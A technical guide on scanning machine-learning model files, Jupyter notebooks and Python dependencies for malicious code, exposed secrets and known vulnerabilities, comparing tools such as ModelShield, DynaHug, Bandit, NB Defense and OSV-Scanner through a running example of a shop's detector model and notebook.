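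ModelShield looks for harmful sequences of actions instead. It has 195 patterns, such as reading a private key, connecting to an outside address and then sending data. A sequence counts only if the program reads from the file it opened, sends data through the socket it connected, and sends roughly as much as it read, allowing for encoding. This prevents false alarms when a model reads a system file and then downloads its weights.

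The drawback is that ModelShield can ignore a suspicious action if nothing harmful follows it. In a check of 10,000 models, it missed one that read a sensitive file and did nothing more. An allowlist like RE-MOAT's would report that read. The allowlist works better for a team that examines a few models by hand, because someone can look into each unexpected line.

### ModelTracer's fixed rules

ModelTracer, an earlier dynamic scanner, uses a short denylist. It traces model loading and flags any of four system calls: `socket`, `connect`, `execve` (which starts a program) and `chmod` (which changes a file's permissions). It also watches for the Python functions `eval` and `exec`.

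These rules are easy to understand but ignore most of what a program can do to files. Malicious code that reads a private key, or overwrites a settings file, need not use any of the four calls. Three groups of researchers have tested the tool:

| Test | Malicious models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 40 of 84 | 0 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, labels close to the original | 38 of 80 | 1 |
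| The same test, with a narrower definition of "malicious" | 17 of 59 | 1 |
| Nambiar and colleagues | 265 of 2,025 | 0 |

The first three rows use nearly the same files. The narrower definition excludes 21 models that did not harm the computer, most of which only printed a message. ModelTracer missed all 21, so its result improves without them. It still missed more than a quarter of the harmful models.

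The low numbers of false alarms may not hold elsewhere. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that 84% of the models this method flagged in an earlier study of Hugging Face were harmless. ModelTracer raises an alarm at any socket, including one a library creates for its own purposes, so its results depend partly on which libraries load during tracing.

### How DynaHug learns what is normal

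DynaHug, which Nambiar and colleagues published in April 2026, learns how harmless models behave as they load and flags any model that behaves differently, rather than using a list of forbidden calls.

The researchers first grouped PyTorch models by their Hugging Face task labels, expecting models for the same task to make similar system calls. The tasks were text generation, text classification and feature extraction, which turns text into numbers that other programs can use. For each task, they collected the 2,000 most-liked models, assuming that popular models were less likely to be malicious, and left out any that Hugging Face had flagged. They used 80% of each group for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

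DynaHug loads each model in its sandbox and uses strace to count the system calls. For every Linux system call, it records whether the model used it (1 or 0) and how many times. For example, a model that calls `read` 2,000 times and never calls `execve` gets 1 and 2,000 for `read`, and 0 and 0 for `execve`. DynaHug rescales the counts so that very common calls don't obscure rare ones.

These records go to a one-class support vector machine, which learns from harmless examples alone. Most classifiers need examples of every class, but there are millions of harmless models and few known malicious ones. The one-class classifier treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the record, and draws a boundary around the region where most of the points lie. It classifies a new model as malicious if the model's point falls outside the boundary.

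The shape of the boundary depends on a measure of similarity called a kernel. With one common kernel, which was among those the researchers tried, the score of a new model *x* is

score(*x*) = Σ *α<sub>i</sub>* exp(−*γ* ‖*x* − *x<sub>i</sub>*‖²) − *ρ*

Here the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of each. The double bars stand for the distance between two points. The exponential term equals 1 when the points coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *γ*. The threshold is *ρ*, and a negative score means the new model lies outside the boundary.

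Suppose there are only two training examples, one unit apart, with weights of 0.5 each and *γ* = 1. The threshold is about 0.684. A new model halfway between them has a similarity of 0.779 to each, so its score is 0.779 − 0.684 = 0.095, and it passes. A model two units from the nearer example and three from the other has a weighted similarity of only 0.009, so its score is −0.675, and the classifier flags it.

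Another setting, *ν*, limits the share of training models that can fall outside the boundary. A higher value tightens the boundary, which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 0.5.

### DynaHug's results

The whole evaluation used more than 25,000 models. These are the main results for each task:

| Task | False alarms | Real malicious models caught | Artificial malicious models caught |
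|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 |

For text generation, DynaHug therefore missed 14 of 2,025 malicious models, compared with 265 for ModelTracer and 958 for the static scanner PickleScan.

The number of times a model makes each call was more informative than whether it makes the call at all. DynaHug missed 14 malicious text-generation models when it used the counts and 339 when it used only whether each call occurred. Adding pairs of consecutive calls reduced the misses to one but increased the false alarms from one to 33.

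The researchers gave the one-class classifier static features, the opcodes from each pickle, as well as the system calls, but the numbers of misses and false alarms did not change. With the opcodes alone, it flagged every harmless model. This result may not hold for other kinds of classifier, since SafePickle got much better results from opcodes with one that had also learned from malicious examples.

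Nambiar and colleagues also gave the traces to two language models. GPT-5.2, from 2025, raised 12 false alarms and missed 221 malicious models, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged 1,337 harmless models. The ModelShield researchers used GPT-5.5 only to review 10,000 models that their scanner had passed. It found one that ran an unexpected system command, and the researchers added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, in one case mistaking a routine search through Python's folders for an attack, so a person still has to check what a language model finds in a trace.

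### How far to trust these results

Nearly all the malicious test files were artificial. Nambiar and colleagues made the 2,000 for text generation by inserting 84 pieces of malicious code into 1,000 harmless models. Many of the files therefore contain the same attack, so detecting them is weaker evidence than detecting 2,000 different attacks would be. The three tasks included only 46 real malicious models, and DynaHug missed four of them.

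The test was not fully independent either. The researchers trained the classifier only on harmless models but chose its settings by checking how well it separated harmless models from malicious ones. They used about half of the 25 real malicious text-generation models for this, then included all 25 in the main results.

The "harmless" labels depend partly on Hugging Face's own scans. If those scans missed a malicious model, DynaHug could have learned its behaviour as normal, or a correct detection could have been counted as a false alarm. Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on the hub in 2026. Choosing popular models for training reduces this risk but does not remove it.

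DynaHug's false-alarm rate also varied. In a smaller test, the default version raised four false alarms on 200 harmless text-generation models, a rate of 2% instead of 0.05%. Grouping models by task made only a small difference in these smaller tests. A classifier trained on all tasks together raised nine false alarms in 200 and missed one malicious model, while the text-generation version missed two.

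DynaHug did much worse in an outside test. The ModelShield researchers ran it on the 336 models in Kellas and colleagues' collection, and it flagged every one, including all 252 harmless models. They explain that the classifier had been trained on text-generation models, so models for other tasks looked abnormal. DynaHug is meant to have a separate classifier for each task, so the test did not use it as intended. But a hub receives models with wrong or missing task labels, and a scanner that flags all of them would be useless there.

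The sandbox may also have contributed. Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge that strace's output varies with the software and hardware. The most important features for detecting malicious models were the numbers of calls to `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex`, which programs use to create and coordinate threads and processes. These numbers could change with a new library version or a different processor. They are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer can't tell what the model did from an unusual number of `futex` calls.

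The shop could not use DynaHug on `detector.pt` as it stands, because none of the three classifiers covers models that find objects in images. The shop would have to collect a large set of harmless object-detection models, run them all in its own sandbox and train a new classifier. For one model, comparing the trace with RE-MOAT's allowlist would take far less work.

Nambiar and colleagues also assume that attackers do not try to detect the analysis. They tested four more advanced attacks, including one that checked for a virtual machine, and DynaHug detected all four. But all four used the same Python library to run the malicious code, so the test gives little evidence about other attacks. RE-MOAT has no special defence against this kind of evasion either. Its developers knew of no malicious model that used such evasion in practice, but that could change if model hubs begin to rely on dynamic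 scans.

### One run in one environment

A dynamic scan shows only one path through a program. Of the known malicious models that ModelShield missed, four called Windows programs that its Linux sandbox did not have. Further runs may reveal more, but they cannot cover every date, input and type of computer that an attacker might use as a trigger.

Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 19 acted only after loading, when the researchers used the model. DynaHug and ModelTracer both stop monitoring once loading ends, so they would miss such attacks.

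To trigger these attacks, ModelShield reads a model's settings to find out what input it takes, then creates a suitable one, such as a random image or a short piece of text. It also looks for the loaded model's other functions and monitors those it can call. The shop can do better for `detector.pt` because it knows how its application will use the model. It should keep tracing while the model processes several photographs of the sizes and file types that customers send, and while the application calls any other model functions it will need.

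## Scanning notebooks

The shop's developers test `detector.pt` and `classifier.keras` in a notebook. Opening a notebook does not normally run its code, but when the user runs a cell, its code has the same access to the computer as the user. The notebook also stores past results, which may include passwords or customers' details. A scan therefore has to check the code for harmful actions and the whole file for exposed sensitive data.

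### What a notebook file contains

Jupyter Notebook, the most popular notebook program, stores each notebook as a JSON file with the extension `.ipynb`. Most other notebook platforms, including Google Colab, use the same format, as Quaranta, Calefato and Lanubile (2022) note in *Pynblint*.

The file is mainly a list of cells. Markdown cells contain formatted text, and code cells contain a program, usually in Python. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow*, show the main fields of a code cell:

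| Field | Contents | What a scanner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| `source` | The cell's code | Dangerous calls, shell commands, passwords |
| `outputs` | Whatever the code printed or displayed when it last ran | Credentials, personal data, active HTML |
| `execution_count` | A number showing when the cell ran, or nothing | Gaps, and cells that ran out of order |
| `metadata` | Display settings and labels from other tools | Unexpected text |

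A notebook can store the same result in several forms. When Python displays a table, for example, the file usually stores it as both HTML and plain text, so anyone removing a customer's name has to remove it from both.

### What an ordinary Python scanner misses

A scanner that looks only for Python files will skip `.ipynb` files. Copying the code into a Python file doesn't fully solve this, because notebooks also accept commands that aren't Python. A line that starts with an exclamation mark runs a shell command. Commands that start with a percent sign, called magics, can install a package, run another file or run a whole cell as a shell script. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) shows a Google DeepMind notebook whose first cell installs packages with `!pip install`.

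Python's parser rejects such a line as a syntax error. Bandit, a widely used open-source security scanner for Python code, then skips the whole file. It lists the file as skipped but reports no issues in it, so a single install command can hide every other problem in the notebook.

A scanner that checks only a notebook's code can also miss problems in the saved outputs. If a developer prints a password while testing, then removes it from the code without running the cell again, the old output still shows the password. Outputs can also contain HTML with JavaScript, which a browser might run when someone opens the notebook.

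Users can also run cells in any order or skip some, so a scanner that reads the file from top to bottom may be checking a different program from the one that produced the saved results. The DeepMind notebook includes an instruction to skip its install cell on users' own machines. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, a developer renamed a function but did not update all the code that called it. The notebook kept working because the old function stayed in memory.

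### A static scan, step by step

1. Parse the file as JSON and list its cells, outputs and attachments.
2. Extract the code in file order, with a comment before each cell giving its number, and note any gaps or reversals in the execution counts.
3. Translate the shell commands and magics into valid Python, and list them separately.
4. Run a code checker such as Bandit on the result.
5. Search the code, text and outputs for credentials, personal data and active HTML.
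6. Collect every import and install command for a dependency check.

Sentra (2026), which sells a notebook scanner, warns that searching a notebook's raw file as text, without parsing it, produces many false alarms from the JSON itself and misses data in HTML tables and encoded images. A scanner that parses the file can read the tables, but finding a password in a saved screenshot takes text recognition or a person.

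Jupyter's conversion tool can do the translation in step 3. It turns `!pip install keras` into a Python function call that takes the original command as a string. Bandit can then parse the file, but it has no rule for that function and does not flag the command, so the commands also need their own list. A reviewer should look for commands that download a file and run it, change settings outside the project, or send data elsewhere. Some commands include a Python variable, such as one holding a web address, whose value may be impossible to determine without running the code.

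Bandit converts the code into a tree of statements and checks each one against its rules. It rates how severe each finding is and how likely it is to be real. It cannot determine whether a file the code opens came from a colleague or a stranger, so someone has to judge the findings in context.

Searches for credentials often combine known formats, telltale words such as "password" and a measure of randomness. The usual measure is entropy:

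*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0, while one that uses all 16 hexadecimal digits equally often has an entropy of 4 bits per character. Keys usually score high because a computer generates them at random. The commit hashes that careful developers use to fix a model's version also score high, so a search based on entropy will raise false alarms in notebooks that contain them.

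### Five cells from the shop's notebook

Suppose the shop's notebook has five code cells, with execution counts of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 2. The last cell ran before the other four, and no cell has a count of 1.

| Cell | What it does | Bandit, after translation | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs `!pip install keras==3.9.0 ultralytics` | Nothing | Keras 3.9.0 has known flaws and does not match the shop's lockfile; `ultralytics` has no version number |
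| 2 | Reads a model hub token from the computer's settings and prints the configuration | Nothing | The saved output shows a token |
| 3 | Loads `detector.pt` with `weights_only=False` | Flags the unsafe load | The option turns off PyTorch's restricted loader |
| 4 | Displays five rows of returns data | Nothing | The saved table contains customers' names and email addresses |
| 5 | Downloads `classifier.keras` from the address in `MODEL_URL` | Flags the download, because the address could be of any kind | No cell defines `MODEL_URL` |

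Bandit finds problems in only two of the five cells. Without the translation it would have found none, because the install command in cell 1 would have made it skip the file.

The token in cell 2 is the most urgent finding. An earlier version of the code printed it, and although the developer has since changed the code, anyone with a copy of the notebook can still read the token in the saved output. The shop should cancel the token as well as clear the output, since older copies of the notebook may remain in the project's history.

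The author needs to explain cell 5. The missing number suggests that a deleted cell once set `MODEL_URL`, so the notebook no longer shows where the shop got its classifier. The team could identify the source from the hash and revision in the inventory if it recorded them at the time.

### NB Defense and Watchtower

NB Defense, a free tool from Protect AI, looks for credentials, personal data, known flaws in dependencies and unsuitable software licences, according to the company's *NB Defense* page. It is available as a command-line program and an extension for JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface. None of these checks covers dangerous code, so a team would still need Bandit and a separate check of shell commands.

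NB Defense uses Yelp's detect-secrets library to find credentials in both code and outputs, according to Protect AI's *Secrets Detection* page. It searches for personal data with an adapted version of Microsoft's Presidio. This search supports only English but recognises some national identifiers, such as UK National Health Service numbers, according to Protect AI's *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* page.

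Both pages tell users to run all the code before scanning, because the tool can only search outputs that exist. That advice suits a developer's own notebook but is dangerous for one from a stranger. In that case, the team should first scan the file as received, then run it in a sandbox and scan the new outputs.

The two versions of the tool check dependencies differently. The extension checks the installed versions of the packages that a notebook imports. The command-line program reads only a project's `requirements.txt` file and ignores any package listed without an exact version, according to Protect AI's *CVE Detection* page. It would therefore miss the shop's old Keras version, which appears only in an install command in the notebook's first cell.

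Watchtower, from Bosch's AIShield business, scans both notebooks and models. According to its README on Ecosyste.ms' *AIShield Watchtower* page, it detects passwords, access tokens, other secrets and personal data in notebooks. The tool combines detect-secrets and Presidio with Whispers, which also searches for secrets, and Safety, which checks Python dependencies. It can automatically find the notebooks in a GitHub or Hugging Face repository, and it sorts its findings into four severity levels.

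A sample report in the README contains two entries for the same secret on the same line because two detection rules matched it, so the number of findings can exceed the number of problems. The entries also point to a Python file, `classification_notebook.py`, which suggests that Watchtower converts notebooks to Python before scanning them. This conversion normally drops the outputs, so a team should test whether Watchtower detects a fake password that appears only in an output.

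Watchtower has also had a serious flaw. HiddenLayer found that the tool loaded the Keras models it was supposed to inspect, so a malicious model could attack the computer doing the scanning. Bosch released a patch on 27 November 2024 but decided that the flaw did not need a CVE.

Neither tool shows much sign of active maintenance in 2026. Protect AI's list of code repositories shows that NB Defense was last updated on 6 February 2025 and ModelScan on 18 February 2026. Protect AI has not marked NB Defense as archived, but Palo Alto Networks now owns the company, as DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI* reports. Watchtower's latest dated activity appears to be the November 2024 patch, and Bosch AIShield promotes a separate product, AISpectra, for scanning models and notebooks.

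The shop could still use either tool to search for secrets, since the formats of passwords and email addresses change slowly. Running current versions of the underlying libraries directly would be safer, because old rules won't detect new kinds of access token. Companies that use Google Cloud can also use its Notebook Security Scanner, which Google still listed as a preview in September 2025.

### What a trusted notebook means

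Jupyter displays a notebook's saved outputs as soon as the user opens it. If Jupyter also ran the JavaScript in those outputs, the script could use the user's browser to make the notebook server run code, even if the user never ran a cell.

Jupyter's trust system guards against this. When a user has produced all of a notebook's outputs and saves the file, Jupyter calculates a signature from the contents and a secret key on that computer. It checks the signature when the user next opens the notebook. If the file came from somebody else, or another program has changed it, Jupyter finds no matching signature, so it removes scripts and other active parts from the saved HTML and does not run the saved JavaScript.

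Users can also mark a notebook as trusted themselves, and may do so just to make an interactive chart work. They should read the outputs first, because trusting the notebook also lets any other script in it run.

Jupyter's "trusted" label applies only to a notebook's outputs and doesn't mean that anyone has checked the code. An untrusted notebook can do anything the user's account permits once the user runs its cells. Running a cell also makes its new output trusted, because Jupyter treats that output as the user's own work.

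Scripts in a notebook can still run if the software that removes them has a flaw. Jiang and colleagues cite CVE-2024-43805, which let an attacker's script run in a JupyterLab user's browser when the user opened a malicious notebook. A static scan can reduce this risk by flagging scripts in outputs and text cells before anyone opens the file.

### Running every cell in a sandbox

For a dynamic scan, the team deletes the saved outputs, prepares a sandbox as it would for a model and runs all the cells from top to bottom in a new session. The tools used to trace models also work for notebooks, but the record should show where each cell starts and ends so a reviewer can match each action to the code that caused it.

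A notebook's actions are harder to judge than a model's because a notebook may legitimately start programs or contact other computers. An allowlist like RE-MOAT's would flag almost any notebook that installs a package, so the reviewer has to judge whether each action fits the purpose of its cell. It is normal for an install command to contact a package index, but there is no obvious reason for a cell that draws a chart to read a folder of private keys.

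Install commands also need internet access, which the sandbox should block. The team can preinstall the expected packages or provide them from a local copy, then treat any other attempted download as a finding.

Running the notebook shows the full text of commands built from variables and the behaviour of newly installed packages and downloaded scripts, which a static scan can only be used to infer. It also shows when something the code needs is missing. For example, the shop's notebook would stop at cell 5 with an error because nothing defines `MODEL_URL`.

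An error like that is not a sign that the notebook is malicious. Jiang and colleagues found error messages in the logs of 89 of 1,038 popular notebooks (9%) on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. But a run normally stops at the first error, so the team should treat the remaining cells as unchecked until it has fixed the cause and run the notebook again.

Even a complete run covers only one order of the cells, and code written to act on Google Colab may do nothing in the sandbox. An automatic run usually doesn't display the outputs in a browser either, so a malicious script in an output wouldn't run. The team should search the new outputs for scripts, as it did the saved ones.

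### How often researchers find problems

Yang and colleagues studied notebook code that closely matched earlier posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They collected notebooks from 188,302 GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2020 and ran Bandit on 193,248 pieces of reused code. Bandit reported 7,039 security violations, about one for every 27 pieces.

Yang and colleagues rated 5,171 of the violations (73%) as low severity and only 66 (0.9%) as high. The low-severity count covers only the ten most common types of violation, so the true share could be as high as 81%. Three types accounted for 61% of all violations: the use of `assert` statements (1,705), imports of pickle (1,464) and random numbers that are too predictable for security purposes (1,130). Assertions and ordinary random numbers rarely matter in a data experiment. A pickle import can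 matter a great deal if the notebook then loads a file from a stranger, but Bandit gives the import the same rating either way.

The researchers conclude that harmful code reuse in notebooks is not a severe problem, but their figures support this only for the code they tested. They checked separate pieces of code rather than whole notebooks, so they could not have found passwords in outputs or dangerous combinations of cells. Pylint, a general code checker, reported 50,297 syntax errors in the same pieces. Bandit can't examine code with syntax errors, so its total may leave out a substantial part of the sample.

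Jiang and colleagues studied 8,647 notebooks from 376 active GitHub projects, as well as the Kaggle notebooks. They reported no security issues in the notebooks themselves, but they did not run a security scanner on them. They examined 230 bugs by hand to classify ordinary programming mistakes, and drew these bugs largely from changes that developers had made to popular projects. The result is weak evidence about passwords in saved outputs, and even weaker evidence about notebooks that an attacker wrote.

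### Flaws in notebook servers

Jiang and colleagues found many more security problems in the software that runs notebooks. Jupyter has a server that runs the code and a web page that lets the user control it. Its developers designed it for one person on one computer, but many organisations now run it on shared or cloud machines, where other people may be able to reach the server.

The researchers searched 40,962 code changes in 156 repositories from three Jupyter organisations. They selected 400 by keywords in the developers' descriptions, used a language model to match these to known types of weakness, and checked the matches by hand. This left 62 security-related changes. The method would have missed any fix with a vague description, so 62 is probably too low.

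Of these changes, 19 concerned failures of protective mechanisms. Fourteen of those involved cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to a server where the visitor is logged in. Another 17 changes concerned access control problems, such as server functions that didn't require a login.

The researchers also collected 60 CVE reports from 2015 to 2024 for Jupyter and related software. Most of those rated high or critical involved similar web and access problems. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024, though this could reflect closer scrutiny as well as more flaws.

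Unsafe settings can be as serious as flaws in the code. In 2022, attackers exploited misconfigured security settings to encrypt users' notebooks and demand payment, in what Jiang and colleagues describe as the first ransomware attack on Jupyter. Some of the code changes in the study deliberately relaxed security to make Jupyter easier to set up. One turned off warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers, which is reasonable on a private laptop but risky on a server that others can reach.

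A scan of an `.ipynb` file can't detect these server problems. The shop should add the notebook server and its version to the inventory, require a login and encrypted connections, and run the server in a container without access to customer data. General security scanners can check the server's code and cloud settings. But when the Jupyter Security Working Group tried several on Jupyter's own software, they produced many false alarms until someone adjusted them to each project, according to 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint*.

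## Scanning libraries and dependencies

The shop's notebook installs two packages in its first cell, and each of them depends on others. A dependency scan has to check all of them for vulnerabilities and malicious code. A vulnerable package contains an accidental flaw, which a scanner finds by comparing the package's version with a database of known flaws. A malicious package contains code that somebody added to do harm. It may be online for only two hours, which is usually too short for a database entry to help, so finding it depends on watching what it does during installation and first use.

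### Resolving the exact versions

A scan for vulnerable packages has four steps:

1. Resolve the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies.
2. Match those versions against a database of advisories, which are published notices of flaws.
3. Decide whether the project can reach the flawed code.
4. Upgrade the package, or isolate the code that uses it.

Python projects often specify a range of versions for a dependency and leave the choice to the installer. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI and found 4,655 (1.2%) that explicitly required at least one version with a known flaw, and 141,044 (37%) whose ranges allowed one. The second figure doesn't count actual installations, since an installer normally picks the newest version in the range.

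A lockfile fixes which version of each dependency is installed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lockfile, because it records names and versions but no hashes. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` record hashes, so the installer can refuse a package whose contents have changed.

OSV-Scanner, a free tool from Google, checks lockfiles against the OSV database. Google's *Project Source Scanning* gives the command for scanning a whole folder as `osv-scanner scan source -r <folder-path>`. For Python, the tool reads `requirements.txt`, `poetry.lock` and several other formats. Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles* describes automatic resolution of indirect dependencies only for Maven, a Java build tool, so a Python team should scan a complete lockfile rather than a list of direct dependencies.

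The tool also skips any file that the project's Git settings exclude. Teams often exclude downloaded models because of their size, so the tool could miss a requirements file in a model's folder. The `--no-ignore` option prevents this.

### Matching PyTorch in the shop's lockfile

Suppose the shop's lockfile contains `torch==2.5.1`, a version of PyTorch. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) describes a flaw in that package with two version limits: introduced in 0, fixed in 2.6.0. The zero means that every earlier version counts as affected. A scanner raises an alert for version *v* if

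introduced ≤ *v* < fixed

The shop gets an alert because version 2.5.1 comes before 2.6.0. The scanner has to compare the parts of a version as numbers, because alphabetical order would put 2.10.0 before 2.6.0.

The flaw is in PyTorch's restricted loader, which a program turns on by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`. Developers used this setting to guard against malicious files, but a file could still run commands. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

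Upgrading to 2.6.0 would clear this alert but leave another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a second flaw in the restricted loader, which lets a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code.

| Advisory | Fixed version | torch 2.5.1 | torch 2.6.0 | torch 2.10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2025-41 | 2.6.0 | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| PYSEC-2026-2286 | 2.10.0 | Affected | Affected | Not affected |

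The shop should therefore move to at least 2.10.0 and scan again, because other advisories may apply to that version.

A flaw often has several identifiers. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), the GitHub entry for the first flaw, lists three other identifiers for it, including CVE-2025-32434. A scanner that doesn't merge them could report the same flaw four times.

Records of the same flaw can also express the affected versions differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* gives the range for the second PyTorch flaw in Git commits, so a scanner that compares only PyPI versions needs the other entry. Linux distributions have their own version numbers. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. If the shop had installed either package through Debian, it would not appear in a Python lockfile.

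Model scanners also belong in the lockfile, where a dependency scan can flag outdated versions. OSV, for example, lists every PickleScan version before 0.0.27 as affected by a counting mistake that hid some imports.

### Flaws without a usable advisory

Version matching finds only vulnerabilities that have a published advisory. It would miss the weakness in Keras's NumPy weight files, for example, because the developers fixed it without one.

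Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities whose CVE entries are disputed. CVE-2023-48022 describes how an outsider could run code through the job interface of Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. Ray's developers disputed the entry, arguing that Ray is meant only for tightly controlled networks. A scanner that leaves out disputed entries would not warn a team whose Ray server is open to the internet, even though the danger is real. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the criminal group TeamPCP is known for exploiting misconfigured Ray dashboards.

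A team using software like Ray should check its settings against the developers' security instructions, because updating the package would not close an open network port.

### Deciding whether the project can reach the flaw

Many alerts concern code that a project never runs. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management (2025)* examined 12 popular projects written in Go, a language whose vulnerability database names the affected functions. Scanners had reported 121 vulnerabilities in these projects. An automatic check of which functions the code calls confirmed only 31 of them.

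That result does not transfer directly to Python. Most advisories don't list the affected functions in machine-readable form, and `torch.load` appears only in the descriptions of the two PyTorch entries. Google's documentation covers call analysis for Go and, experimentally, Rust, but not Python. The Rust version runs build scripts from the project's dependencies, so it needs a sandbox even though users may assume it is a static scan.

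Tools that analyse Python can need a lot of memory. The *Reachability analysis* page of depscan, an open-source scanner, recommends at least 32 GB for large projects and 40 GB for the Python application DejaCode.

For a few serious alerts, a developer can check by hand whether the code reaches the flaw. The shop's web application opens `detector.pt` by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`, so it reaches both flaws in the restricted loader. The notebook uses `weights_only=False` and never runs that loader. A reachability tool might correctly mark both alerts as irrelevant to the notebook, but the notebook is in more danger than the application because it lets the pickle call any function.

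Even if an application can reach the flawed code, an attacker may not be able to exploit it. *VEX-Bench (2026)*, a test of whether language-model agents can judge exploitability, notes that exploitation may also depend on a program's configuration and environment. For example, if the application can open only a file that the shop made, an outsider would first need a way to replace that file.

A negative result, meaning that the tool found no path to the flawed function, needs more caution. Reachability tools build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, but Python programs can choose a function by name while running, as model loaders often do. A Keras configuration or a Hydra `_target_` entry may name a function that appears nowhere in the team's code, so the call graph would lack that path. *When Static Reachability Says No (2026)* checks negative verdicts for Python against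 what happens when the programs run. A team can do the same on a small scale by running its tests and recording whether they reach the flawed function, although other inputs may reach it even if the tests don't.

### Upgrading or isolating the package

Upgrading is usually the best fix, but another package may require the old version of PyTorch, and the new version may need different graphics drivers. The shop should upgrade PyTorch in a copy of the project, check that both image models give the same results as before, and then save the new lockfile.

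If the shop can't upgrade yet, it can keep the application from reaching the vulnerable code. It could open `detector.pt` once in a sandbox, save the weights as safetensors, and have the application load only the new file. It could also run the detector in a container with no credentials and no internet access. That would limit the damage but leave the flaw in place, so the alert should stay open.

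*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The team should therefore keep scanning a package for new advisories after upgrading it.

### What makes machine-learning projects harder to scan

**Compiled code inside packages.** Python developers usually distribute packages as wheels, which are ready-to-install archives. A wheel may contain compiled C or C++ libraries with their own versions and flaws, but the lockfile lists only the Python package.

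*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications (2026)* presents PyXSieve, a tool for finding these libraries. It unpacks the wheels, identifies each compiled library and its version, and builds a call graph that crosses from Python into the compiled code. For a selected set of CVEs, the researchers found 39 packages whose latest wheels contained a vulnerable library that the package's Python code could reach. For each case, they wrote a short Python program and used a debugger to confirm that it reached the flawed function.

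The tool also accounts for fixes that Linux distributions apply to old versions. A distribution may fix a flaw without adopting the developers' new release, so a scanner that checks only the original version number would raise a false alarm.

**GPU images.** A container image for running models on a graphics processor typically combines an operating system, Nvidia's libraries and Python packages. Scanning the Python lockfile covers only the Python packages. OSV-Scanner can also examine an image layer by layer for Alpine, Debian, Ubuntu and Python packages, according to Google's page on the tool. A library copied into the image by hand has no package record, so the team should list such libraries itself.

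**Copied code.** Developers sometimes copy C or C++ code from one project into another. The copy keeps the flaws but loses the original name and version. OSV-Scanner tries to estimate which version the code came from and returns the vulnerabilities for that version. Later edits to the copy can make the estimate wrong and prevent the original project's fix from applying cleanly. If a program copied llama.cpp's GGUF reader before July 2025, for example, its maintainers would have to apply the overflow fixes themselves.

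A model that uses `auto_map` has its own Python files in its repository, and these have no package name for a scanner to look up. The team can pin the repository to a commit and scan the files with Bandit, but it also needs to list the packages they import, because some may be missing from the project's lockfile.

### Transformers4Rec and its checkpoint loader

A library can also expose its users by opening files unsafely. Nvidia's Transformers4Rec is a library for training recommendation models, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and its training state, and load it later to resume training.

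*CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes how Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative found a flaw in a library function that loads model checkpoints. The function passed the file to `torch.load` without any safety setting, so opening a malicious checkpoint could run commands before the library had loaded any weights. The commands would run with the privileges of the program that opened the file, which in some installations meant full control of the machine.

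The pickle format's behaviour was well known, and PyTorch had a restricted loader. The mistake was the library's choice of call, which its users had no reason to inspect. A developer could have followed Nvidia's instructions, never mentioned pickle in their own code, and still have been exposed.

The researchers reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and Nvidia published an advisory 83 days later, on 13 August. In between, a version scan would have missed the flaw, but searching the library's code for `torch.load` could have found it. Nvidia replaced the call with a custom loader that accepts only approved classes.

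Newer PyTorch releases set `weights_only=True` by default, so the same line of library code can be dangerous with one PyTorch version and much safer with another. An advisory that covers a single package can't fully describe a risk that depends on both the library and the PyTorch version.

### Malicious packages and a compromised scanner

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects, often with names that resemble popular ones. The main attacks on machine-learning developers in 2026 instead put malware into packages that people already used:

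| Date in 2026 | Package | Malicious version | When the malware ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy, a security scanner | 0.69.4 | When the user ran the scanner |
| 24 March | LiteLLM, a library for calling many AI services | 1.82.7 | When a program imported the affected part |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | 1.82.8 | After installation, without an import |
| 11 May | `mistralai`, Mistral's Python package | 2.4.6 | When a program imported it |
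| 21 October | LiteLLM | 1.107.0 | Whenever Python started |

Willison (2026) describes the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. Unlike in the other March version, the malware was in a type of file that Python processes at start-up, so installing the package was enough to expose the user. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the May attack says that LiteLLM was safe because it never imports Mistral's package.

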